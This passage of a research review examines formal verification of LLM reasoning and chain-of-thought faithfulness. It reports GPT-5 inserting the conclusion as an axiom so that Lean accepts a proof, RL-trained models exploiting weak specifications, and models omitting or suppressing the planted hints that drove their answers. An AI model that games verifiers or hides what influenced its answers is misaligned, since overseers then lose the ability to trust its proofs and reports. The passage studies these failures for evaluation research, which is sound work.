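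Between 87% and 99% of the responses compiled. When the models could choose their answer, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right. When the prompt demanded a particular answer, they reported failure instead of forcing a proof in 40% to 76% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed 124 wrong answers and judged that 95 of them rested on faithful translations.

Kim and colleagues also looked for problems in which a model had proved both "true" and "false". This cannot happen if the premises are consistent and the translation stays the same. They found 7 to 11 such problems in FOLIO for each model and prompt, but most were due to errors in the data. One story, for example, has a premise that James works in the lab, followed by a premise that he does not. Without the faulty problems, 0 to 4 remained.

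They conclude that there was no systematic gaming in the unified setting. The evidence supports this for gaming that leads to wrong answers or conflicting proofs, but it is weaker for mistranslations that happen to give the right answer, because those show up in neither count. The hint may also have had some effect. With it, 17 of 49 wrong answers rested on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

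Training against a verifier could also produce behaviour that prompting does not. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs by rewarding them whenever a verifier accepted the result. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from exploiting specifications too weak to require the intended program. On a filtered set of tasks, a later version of the training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. A model that writes its own specifications would have even more room to exploit them than these models, which did not write theirs.

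### Separating translation from proof

Kim and colleagues designed their two-stage setting to limit that freedom. The model first writes the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In a second call, it receives this code and the original problem, and is told to write the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem.

GPT-5 ignored the instruction and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two runs on faulty problems and had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the other 105. In 59 of them, GPT-5 had stated the conclusion itself as an axiom, which makes the proof one line long. Another 17 added general knowledge, 13 added invented facts and 12 added axioms that produced a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs had taken more attempts, which suggests that it added them after failing to find a proof without them.

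The design probably encouraged it. In 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems the conclusion is false or uncertain, so a faithful version of the theorem has no proof. The second prompt is still a request for a proof, and its only example shows a successful one. GPT-5 could answer "uncertain", but it could not revise the theorem. The result is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-5 would do in a system that lets it revise the translation.

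DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the code in the second stage. Its errors were in the translation itself, so comparing the two stages cannot reveal them. Case 177 shows the difference. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion states that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The conclusion does not follow without a rule connecting medals won at a place with medals won at the games held there.

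GPT-5 used separate predicates for the place and the event. Its premise was `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` and its goal was `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics`. It could not derive the goal, so it added the goal as an axiom, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", apparently because it identified the axiom as illegitimate, but a system that used only Lean's result would have recorded the goal as proved.

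DeepSeek-R1 translated both the premise and the goal as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`. This made the proof trivial, as DeepSeek-R1 had written in its reasoning. The model answered "true", which matches the label, and the language-model judge did not flag the mistranslation.

Most people would read the sentence as DeepSeek-R1 does, and the answer is right. But DeepSeek-R1 made the inference from Tokyo to the Olympics during translation, so Lean does not test it. The missing rule is also less safe than it looks, because Tokyo hosted the summer games in 1964 too, and a country can win the most medals at one games in a city but not at another. If the rule were a separate premise, a reviewer could see this problem and object.

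### What counts as false

A translation can also fail because it uses the wrong logic, even if every sentence is translated correctly. If a railway timetable lists trains at 9:00 and 11:00, passengers conclude that there is no train at 10:00 because they assume the timetable is complete. Part of ProofWriter makes the same assumption, called the closed-world assumption. Lean's classical logic does not, so the listed times neither prove nor refute that there is a train at 10:00.

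In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) translated 187 questions from their benchmark into Lean with an ordinary program, so no language model could have misread them. Each question asks whether a statement is true or false given a small set of facts and rules, and a statement that does not follow from the rules is labelled "false". Lean had to accept a proof of the statement for a "true" label and a proof of its negation for a "false" label.

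| Version of the problems | "True" labels confirmed | "False" labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| Redundant rule removed | 42 of 42 | none in the sample |
| Necessary rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The third row shows the cause most clearly. Removing a rule that a conclusion depends on makes the conclusion impossible to derive, but does not show that it is false. The benchmark changes the label to "false", but in classical logic the conclusion is undecided, so Lean confirms none of the 20 labels.

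The figures for the contradictory problems mean little, because any statement and its negation both follow from contradictory premises. Without those problems, Lean confirmed 92 of 93 "true" labels and 12 of 52 "false" ones, or 23%.

Bao and colleagues suggest adding an axiom that turns "not derivable" into "false", but their own system uses Lean for "true" and a simpler rule-following program for "false". Either method works if the whole text follows one convention about missing information, as a benchmark does. Ordinary text mixes conventions, so the translator has to decide sentence by sentence which one applies. A guest list is normally complete, so a missing name means the person was not invited, but a medical record that mentions no allergy does not show that the patient has none.

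### Translating a logic textbook

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models formalize a connected body of material rather than short single steps. Its benchmark, LCS-Bench, is built from a textbook on automatic theorem proving. Each of the 327 main tasks covers one numbered definition, lemma, theorem or example. The model receives the text of the item, the Lean code for the material the item depends on, and a template with the names to use. It has to write the missing Lean declarations, on average between six and seven per item.

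A program then compares the result with an expert-reviewed reference version. It checks for definitional equivalence, which roughly means that Lean can reduce the two expressions to the same form. For definitions and theorems, it also tries to prove the two versions equivalent automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 did best of the 17 models, each with a pass rate of 20.3%. Both could compile their code and revise it over up to 20 turns.

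A model's code matched the reference for 20.3% of the textbook items. This underestimates how many translations were right, because the comparison program cannot recognise every correct alternative. The standard is also strict, since one mismatch fails the whole item, just as one rejected step fails a whole chain. The figure does not estimate translation accuracy for chains of thought, where most steps are much simpler than a definition in proof theory.

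The benchmark shows that code that compiles is often a wrong translation. With the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced code that compiled for 98.5% of the items but passed on only 18.0%. Compiler messages helped the models repair their syntax but barely changed how often the code matched. Items that referred to a figure or used informal notation were the hardest.

Feng, Pu and colleagues encountered an error that compiled while they were building the reference version. One rule in the book allows a proof to go from a statement about an arbitrary object $y$ to the same statement about everything. A condition ensures that $y$ is arbitrary. Without it, one could assume that $y$ is even and conclude that every number is even. The condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the language model that formalized the rule left it out. Lean accepted the definition, and the early reviews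 missed the omission. The error became apparent only when later proofs kept failing, and even then the model could not determine whether the proofs were difficult or the rule was wrong.

### Remedies and what they miss

An ordinary program can catch some errors by comparing the axioms before and after the proof, which is how Kim and colleagues found GPT-5's additions. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, proposes an audit that inspects the axioms, searches for forbidden proof methods, tests whether the negation has a proof or counterexample, and scores how well the statement matches the text. Inspecting the axioms would catch the one added in Case 177. DeepSeek-R1's version has no suspicious axiom, so only the matching score could catch it, but Kim and colleagues' language-model judge missed this kind of error.

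Back-translation turns the formal statement back into ordinary language so that a person or a model can compare it with the original. It should catch large losses of meaning, such as when a sentence about a line segment comes back as "twelve equals twelve". It is much weaker when the formal symbols look right but mean something else in Lean. Translating Qwen Plus's theorem back gives the same wrong equation as the altered step, so the formal version looks faithful, and the English does not show that Lean's division discards remainders. In Case 177, back-translation would give "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which a reader might well accept as a paraphrase.

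One test is to translate the same text several times independently and check whether the translations disagree, much as *SymDiag* compares its two versions of a chain. In the two-stage setting, the models gave the same answer in all three runs on only 61% to 72% of the problems. One run translated "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person, and another translated it as a claim about everyone. Amazon's commercial checker, which a later section describes, also uses redundant translation.

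Comparing several translations works best when mistakes are random, because random mistakes rarely match. If three translators each mistranslate 10% of steps independently, all three will mistranslate the same step only 0.1% of the time, and even then their mistakes may differ. Silent corrections, however, often match. Translators that repair $2 \times 54 = 118$ will all write 108, because there is only one correct product, so they will agree even though every translation is unfaithful. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence for wrong steps whose correct version is obvious, which are the steps that matter most to a checker.

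Translations are also hard to compare when each model chooses its own words, because a solver treats "owns" and "has" as unrelated. A language model used to match the words may pair two that differ in meaning. DeepSeek-R1 once translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the matching model accepted it.

A third remedy is to hide the rest of the reasoning from the translator, which should make it less likely to alter a premise to fit the conclusion. VeryTrace does this by using separate calls for the problem and the chain, which helped on planning tasks. However, the translators in FaithformBench were given only one step and the earlier steps it relied on, and they still corrected errors. Hiding the rest of the solution does not help if the mistake is visible in the step itself, as in $2 \times 54 = 118$.

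Hiding only the need for a proof does not seem to be enough either. In the first stage of the two-stage setting, DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to translate the premises and the conclusion together without proving anything, but it still gave the Olympic premise the same form as the conclusion. A stricter version would translate the premises and the conclusion in separate calls. Nobody in these studies tried this, and it would bring back mismatched vocabulary. It could also increase error induction, because a model given less of the problem is more likely to leave out a condition stated elsewhere, such as that three numbers are the roots of an equation.

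Human review can catch all these kinds of error, but it is slow. The experts on LCS-Bench spent about six person-months on 341 textbook items and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and central theorems. That is nearly three hours per item, including repairs. Tan reports that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to state one theorem in Lean for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent result. Reviewing a step in a chain of thought takes far less time, but a model can write thousands of steps in an hour.

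Reviewers make mistakes as well. Experts wrote the FOLIO problems, but Kim and colleagues found that seven of the 203 they used had contradictory premises and one had a wrong label. A conditional certificate like *FOL-Proof*'s could help by listing the assumptions a reviewer has to confirm, but the reviewer must still understand both the subject and the formal language. A tax lawyer can tell whether a rule leaves out an exception but may not know how Lean divides whole numbers, and a Lean expert may have the opposite problem.

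## Counts of what written reasoning contains

Long chains of thought contain many sentences that make no claim, such as "Let me double-check that." These sentences are neither valid nor invalid, so a translator has nothing to translate. How much of a model's written reasoning consists of inferences that a deductive check could test?

The five studies discussed below label each step of a reasoning trace (a reasoning model's chain of thought) by what the step does, such as planning or calculating. These labels do not show whether a solver could test the step, so none of the studies directly measures the share of reasoning that a solver could test. In FaithformBench, about 15% of steps contained nothing to prove, but its steps came from correct solutions to mathematics problems, while reasoning traces also contain false starts, doubts and repeated checks.

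### Labelling the steps

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 30 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote for problems in mathematics, chemistry and physics. They divided each trace into about 44 steps, mostly sentences or clauses, gave each step one of eight labels, and drew links between steps. Four labels (reasoning, planning, fact and restatement) account for 91.3% of the steps. That total includes plans and recalled facts as well as inferences, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the reasoning logical checking can reach. Links from a premise to a conclusion make up 41.0% of all links, but this isn't a share of steps, because a conclusion with three premises has three links. The paper gives no figure for agreement between labellers.

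In a larger study also titled *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label each of 31 traces from the same model. Their agreement on the step labels was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models then labelled 1,260 traces written by five open models, a total of 247,700 steps. The traces covered 30 problems from a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), 198 graduate-level science questions and 24 debating topics, such as whether to prohibit flag burning. Reasoning was the most common label, while assumptions made up 2.8% of steps and examples 1.1%.

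Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, measured what share of DeepSeek-R1's tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, went to computation and to conjecture. They took traces that ended in a wrong answer on problems about the rank of a matrix, split them at line breaks, and had another model, o4-mini, label each piece as conjecture, computation or other. Computation fell from about 65% of tokens for the smallest matrices to below 40% at the seventh level of difficulty, and conjecture accounted for much of the difference. Of all the studies, this one comes closest to measuring the share of text that software could check. But finding a rank is almost entirely calculation, so the share is probably lower in other subjects. The 65% may also rest on few traces, since models got most of the easiest problems right and the analysis used only wrong answers.

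The mix of steps also changes with training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to split a 15-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME 2025 into steps, and sorted them into eight categories. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote fewer unproductive steps and a larger share of non-linear steps, such as checking or going back. A count for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

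*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives models tasks that require finding the best explanation of some evidence, such as diagnosing a patient or solving a detective story. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning traces on thirteen measures, including how much uncertainty they express and how many hypotheses they contain. The judge gave scores rather than counting steps, so the results don't show what share of steps are of any given kind. Salimi and colleagues read samples of the judge's output but did not test it systematically. The decisive step in these tasks is usually defeasible, meaning that new evidence could overturn it, so a solver could confirm every calculation in a diagnosis and still have no way to test the diagnosis itself.

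### Sorting the labels by what software can test

The table sorts the studies' labels into four groups. The sorting is approximate, because the researchers designed their labels for other purposes.

| Group | Labels that mostly belong here | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claims testable for entailment | Restatement, conclusion, part of "reasoning" | Test whether the claim follows from earlier text |
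| Calculations | Computation, part of "reasoning" | Run the calculation again |
| Plans, questions and guesses | Planning, reflection, conjecture | Find no inference to test |
| Defeasible judgments | Choice of the best explanation, part of "reasoning" | Test entailment, which good judgments also fail |

The label "Reasoning" appears in three rows and could appear in all four. Lee and colleagues instruct labellers to use it for the conclusion that an inequality has no real solutions, which a solver could test, and for a subtraction of two energies, which a program could run. They also use it for "let the speed of the spacecraft be $v$", which contains no claim, and for the claim that a higher tax on cigarettes will reduce demand, which is reasonable but has exceptions. The share of steps with this label therefore does not measure the share that a deductive check could reach, and they do not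 split the label further.

Facts and assumptions fit none of the groups well. A translator can formalize the statement that hydrochloric acid is a strong acid, but the question rarely entails it, so a checker has to accept it as a premise or look it up. An assumption may be deliberately false, as in a proof by contradiction, where the model assumes the opposite of the claim and derives something impossible. A checker has to confine the assumption to the steps that depend on it. Otherwise, the contradiction remains among the premises and every later step passes.

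A conjecture such as "The rank is probably 3" makes a claim, and a program could test it by computing the rank. But the model has given no premises for the claim, so there is no inference to check.

Checkers that skip this sorting make avoidable mistakes. Process reward models are classifiers trained to spot wrong steps in a solution. When Lee and colleagues applied some to these traces, 24% to 51% of the steps the classifiers flagged as wrong were plans or reflections, which cannot be logically wrong. Reflections are still evidence of whether a step is correct. When a reasoning model commented favourably on one of its steps in mathematics or science, the step was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% when the comment was negative. Another language model judged which steps were correct. A deductive check discards this evidence because it cannot use sentences like "this seems off".

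### Why "forward reasoning" is not the same as valid reasoning

Labelling schemes often have a category, such as "forward reasoning", for steps that build on earlier text and move toward the answer. The label describes a step's role in the trace, so counting these steps as deductions would include errors, such as a wrong sum that the model goes on to use.

Some good forward steps also fail an entailment test. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model works through squares such as $7^2 = 49 = 4 \times 12 + 1$ and infers that perfect squares have the form $4n$ or $4n + 1$. The conclusion is true, but no list of examples entails it. The model would have to add a proof, for example by showing that an even number $2k$ has the square $4k^2$ and an odd number $2k + 1$ has the square $4(k^2 + k) + 1$.

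Counting forward steps also misses some deductions. A model that checks its answer by deriving it again is reasoning deductively, but a labeller may classify the whole passage as verification. Lee and colleagues criticise *Thought Anchors*, an earlier labelling scheme by Bogdan and colleagues, for giving every step in a final check the same label, whether or not the step contains an inference.

The direction of inference does not seem to distinguish good reasoning from bad in explanatory tasks either. Salimi and colleagues scored how far traces moved from evidence to hypothesis, and the average was 0.70 for traces with correct answers and 0.69 for those with wrong ones. Unresolved contradictions, however, were more common in failed traces from the first steps onward. A language model found the contradictions in this study, but a solver can look for them even in reasoning that it cannot test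 for entailment.

### One invented trace, counted three ways

In an invented example, a school is taking 46 pupils and 4 teachers to a museum. A minibus seats 16 passengers and costs £90 to hire, the hire firm takes 10% off for four or more, and the budget is £330. A model is asked whether the school should book minibuses and writes ten sentences in reply.

| | Sentence (invented) | What it adds |
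|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll start with the number of people. | Plan |
| 2 | There are 46 pupils and 4 teachers, which makes 50 people. | Calculation |
| 3 | Three minibuses hold 3 × 16 = 48, so they are too few for everyone. | Calculation; claim testable for entailment |
| 4 | Could a few pupils walk? | Question |
| 5 | That would probably be unsafe. | Defeasible judgment |
| 6 | Four minibuses cost 4 × £90 = £360. | Calculation |
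| 7 | The discount applies, which brings the price down to £324. | Claim testable for entailment; calculation |
| 8 | So the hire is within the budget. | Claim testable for entailment |
| 9 | The roads will probably be quiet, too. | Defeasible judgment |
| 10 | The school should book four minibuses. | Claim testable for entailment |

Six of the ten sentences (2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10) contain something testable, so coverage by sentence is 60%. The trace contains ten claims, not counting information copied from the question. Four are calculations, four can be tested for entailment and two are defeasible, so coverage by claim is 80%.

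Seven of the eight testable claims pass. The last one fails because the premises show that the school can afford four minibuses, but no premise connects this to what the school should do. The whole chain therefore fails, and the pass rate for this sample of one chain is 0%.

A checker could add the premise that a school should book transport it needs and can afford. With that premise and a calculation showing that four minibuses have enough seats, sentence 10 might pass, but sentences 5 and 9 still would not follow from anything. Deleting them would let the chain pass but make the argument worse, because sentence 5 is the model's only reason for rejecting a cheaper plan, in which two people walk and the school hires three minibuses.

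The count by sentence also depends on punctuation. If the model had written sentence 7 as two sentences, coverage by sentence would rise to 7 out of 11, or 64%, with no change in the reasoning. Real counts also depend on how the text is divided. When a language model and a human divided traces differently in the larger *ReasoningFlow* study, the model usually made the finer division. Counting claims instead of sentences avoids the dependence on punctuation, but someone then has to decide what counts as one claim.

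### Why long traces fail

Pass rates fall as chains get longer, and real traces are much longer than ten sentences. QwQ-32B averaged about 456 steps per AIME 2024 problem. Even if every step were testable and had an independent 99% chance of passing, a 44-step trace would pass about 64% of the time and a 456-step trace only about 1%. For half of the 456-step traces to pass, each step would need to pass about 99.85% of the time.

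Failures are not independent, since one mistake often causes others. But requiring every step to pass also penalises models for mistakes that they correct. In one chemistry trace, a model calculates the mass of a group of atoms as $16 + 13 = 31$, where both the 13 and the sum are wrong, then replaces this with $16 + 29 = 45$. A checker that requires every step to pass would reject the trace even though the correction is right.

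Such mistakes are common. In QwQ-32B's answers to the 198 science questions, a judge model marked 3,398 steps as wrong, or about 17 per question. In a manual check of 153 marked steps, about 20% were not errors. Lee and colleagues found that, averaged over three reasoning models and two sets of problems, about 80% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, 6% fed into a correct answer, and 14% led to a wrong one.

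Testing only the steps that the final answer draws on would therefore make more sense. A checker has to identify those steps from the links between them, and language models were worse at linking steps than at labelling them. Measured against human annotations, the best model had an F1 score of 65 out of 100 for links and 87 for labels. If the model misses a link, the checker may skip a step that the answer depends on. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 errors that had seemed unconnected to the answer and found that a missing link explained 10% of them.

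### What the counts cannot show

Most of the labels come from language models, whose mistakes may not cancel out. Lee and colleagues tried Gemini 3.1 Pro as a labeller and found that it tended to label facts, reflections and conclusions as reasoning, which would inflate any count of inferences. They used a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, for most of the step labels, and it may have the same tendency. Results can also change with the labeller. When GPT-5.1 relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of errors unconnected to the answer was almost the same (89.3% and 89.7%), but the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

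Mathematics and science dominate the samples. *OMEGA*'s count covers one type of mathematics problem, *Apriel-Reasoner*'s covers one competition, and only 24 of the 252 problems in the larger *ReasoningFlow* study are debating topics. Lee and colleagues found that the structure of traces depended more on the subject than on the model. In mathematics, traces more often went from one inference to the next, while traces on debating topics tended to list separate arguments. A share measured on competition problems is therefore weak evidence of the share in reasoning about legal or medical advice.

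Outside researchers cannot see the reasoning traces of many commercial models. Sun and colleagues could not analyse o3 or o4 because OpenAI hides their reasoning. Lee and colleagues labelled only open models, but they expect other reasoning models to produce similar traces because the three they tested did so despite separate training. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside the companies can check it. *AbductionBench* included commercial models by asking them to write out their reasoning in the answer, though this might differ from their hidden reasoning. If a company publishes only a summary of the hidden text, a checker can test only the summary, which may omit or repair a faulty step.

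Even an available trace may be hard to read. None of the five studies measured how easily people can follow the traces. Lee and colleagues' labellers showed high agreement, which is indirect evidence that QwQ-32B-Preview's traces were readable, because people who cannot follow a text would rarely choose the same labels for its sentences. But that model dates from 2024, and later training may produce denser text.

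Pardinas and colleagues trained their model with a penalty on very long outputs. On AIME 2025, the trained model wrote about as many steps as before but used roughly 35% fewer tokens per step in correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%. They attribute the shorter steps to tighter expression, which is plausible given the better accuracy. They did not test whether these steps were harder to formalize. A model trained this way might replace sentences 6 to 8 of the museum example with "£360, less 10%, fine". A person who has read the question can work out what this means, but a translator would have to reconstruct the missing claims before a solver could test them, and might correct a mistake in the process.

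## Experiments on reasoning the model does not write down

A chain of thought can pass every logical check and still lack causal faithfulness, because the model may have relied on something it never wrote down. To test for this, researchers change the prompt or the chain and see how this affects the answer, or they measure the computation inside the model.

### Hints planted in the question

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. They added features to prompts to push models toward a particular answer, such as worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them. A model that picks option (A) because every earlier answer was (A), but explains its choice with facts about the subject, has left out a cause of its answer.

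Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models did not omit it simply for lack of space.

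Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. One hint only reordered the options and rarely had an effect. The other five added text to the prompt and produced 10,276 such switches. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged relying on the hint in its chain of thought in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

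The rate also depended on the kind of hint and the judging method. The last column of the table comes from a second method, which searched the chains for key phrases and sent only those that contained none to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
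| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The letter that the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points. A model might write "the professor thinks it is B, but I should work it out", and then argue for B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to judge whether the chain depended on the hint, and could reasonably answer no. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the definition of faithfulness used. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

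Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint, in which case a chain that does not mention the hint has left nothing out. When a model has low confidence in its answer, any change to the prompt may change that answer, and the new one will sometimes be the hinted option by chance.

A rougher keyword count found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats it as a divergence between the two texts. But brevity may explain part of the gap, because a final answer is normally much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it. Whatever the cause, a checker that receives only the final answer will usually test a text that doesn't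 mention the hint, even when the model mentioned it earlier.

### A valid chain that leaves out the hint

Suppose a shop hires out bicycles at £6 for the first hour and £4 for each further hour, and a multiple-choice question asks for the price of five hours. Without a hint, the model answers £26, because it adds £6 to five hours at £4. The experimenters then add that a professor thinks the answer is £22. The model switches to £22 and writes:

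1. One of the five hours is the first, which leaves four further hours.
2. Four further hours cost 4 × £4 = £16.
3. With £6 for the first hour, the price is £22.

To test the conclusion, write $f$ for the number of further hours and $p$ for the price in pounds. The solver receives the facts and the negation of the conclusion:

$$f = 5 - 1, \qquad p = 6 + 4f, \qquad p \neq 22.$$

The first equation gives $f = 4$, so the second gives $p = 22$, which contradicts the third formula. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the step passes. Feng and colleagues' checker would pass this chain without adding common-sense premises, since every premise comes from the question. None of the formulas includes the professor's opinion, and adding it as a premise would not change the result.

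The verdict is correct, since the chain proves that the price is £22. How the model arrived at that price doesn't matter to a customer who only wants the price, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to let the model quote prices on its own, because without a professor the model quotes £26.

Most experiments use hints that point to a wrong answer. The chain must then contain an invalid step or a false premise that a check could find. If the professor had said £30, for example, the model could have written that the customer renews the hire every hour, so each hour counts as a first hour. The solver would accept the calculation, because five times £6 is £30, and the error could be caught only by judging whether the premise is true.

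A hint can have even more influence when the question has no provable answer. Suppose a model is asked which of two applicants to hire and has learned that one of them is the manager's nephew. It could list only true facts that favour him, add the rule that these facts decide the matter, and conclude that he should get the job. The facts it omits cannot make this argument invalid, because in classical logic a valid argument stays valid when premises are added.

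### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out one cause and still describe the others correctly. A model performs so many operations that any readable account has to omit most of them. They accept that some chains of thought are unfaithful, but deny that failing to mention a hint is enough to show it.

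One study tested three small models on general-knowledge and science questions. When a hint made a model switch its answer, at least 80% of the reasoning chains did not mention the hint, so the hint test counted them as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced these chains with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The answers that changed had depended on the chain, even though the chain did not mention the hint.

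Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write 128 chains for each question, and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b at $k = 16$. They infer that the chains without the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the figure must rise with $k$ if a single chain has any chance of mentioning the hint. If that chance is 13%, independently for each chain, the probability for 16 chains is

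$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

The result is therefore what we would expect if 87% of the chains left out the hint. A user normally reads only one chain. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an option.

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis is stronger evidence. It separates the effect of a hint that passes through the written chain from the effect that bypasses it. For example, one can remove the hint from the question, keep the chain the model wrote with the hint, and see whether the answer still moves toward the hinted option. They found that chains that never mention a hint can carry part of its effect. In these cases, the hint leads the model to write an argument for one option, and the argument then makes the model more likely to choose that option. A logical check of the argument is worthwhile here because the answer partly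 depends on it, but the check cannot show why the model argued for that option.

### Cutting and altering the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran several tests, including replacing a chain of thought with dots. They used a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

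The results varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the model's accuracy rose from 28% without a chain to 43% with one. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed fewer than 10% of answers. The model got 96% of the easiest set right with or without a chain.

When the chain affects the answers, it does not always make them more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from civil service exams, the chain had its second-largest effect on the answers but raised accuracy by only 1 point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, the chain lowered accuracy by almost 5 points.

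One example uses a question about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty percent of them own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, but the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly nearer to 6%. The model clearly used the altered number, but something else must have affected its final choice.

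Giving the model dots instead of a chain of thought did not raise its accuracy, however many dots there were. The benefit of a chain therefore did not come only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the chain made little difference, which suggests that its meaning helped rather than its exact phrasing. These results come from one 2023 model, and later models trained to write long chains may use them differently.

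Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on newer but much smaller models. They took 7,691 chains in which Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model followed inserted errors more often on tasks where its normal accuracy was lower. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic (normal accuracy 86.5%), 22.3% on exam questions in many subjects (74.8%), and 40.9% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9%).

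Jia and Mu point out that the comparison is flawed because the errors in school arithmetic were changed numbers or operators, while the other errors were false statements. They therefore also inserted false statements into school arithmetic, which made 6.5% of the answers wrong, and changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic of Big-Bench Hard, which made 64.5% wrong. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of error.

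A high rate does not always mean that the model was reasoning from the altered step. Some of the inserted sentences only assert that a wrong option is correct. Among the exam subjects, errors spread most often in "global facts" (53.7%), where a question usually requires knowing a figure. A model that does not know the figure may accept any confident assertion. The rate for Big-Bench Hard may also be too high, since human annotators judged that the model had ignored the inserted error in 40% of one group of these cases.

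### What an unchanged answer shows

If the answer stays the same after experimenters alter the chain, the model can reach that answer without the original text, but the original text may still have had an effect. Suppose they change the second step of the chain in the bicycle example to 4 × £4 = £12, and the model still answers £22. The model may never have used that step. It may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which requires close use of the text, or it may have gone back to the prices in the question because the step no longer fitted them.

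It is hard to tell whether a model ignored an error or corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model judge which of the two had happened in 15,336 continuations that did not follow the error. The share judged to have ignored it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. The number of wrong answers did not depend on those instructions, so it is the more reliable result. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, errors affected the answer less often than in the other models. This could mean that training for reasoning makes a model check its text more carefully, rather than rely on it less.

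An answer can also have two causes, either of which may be enough to produce it. For example, a model may work out an answer internally and also write out a calculation that gives the same result. If experimenters remove the calculation, the answer does not change because the internal result remains. The answer might also stay the same if they could block the internal result and leave the calculation in place. Either test alone would suggest that the cause it removed had no effect.

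A changed answer is clearer evidence, but it shows only that the text influences the answer, not that the text describes the computation that produced the answer. Jia and Mu limit their claims accordingly. In the bicycle example, the professor's opinion might have led the model to write the calculation, which might have led it to answer £22. In that case, cutting the chain short would change the answer even though the chain doesn't mention the professor's opinion.

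### Measurements inside the model

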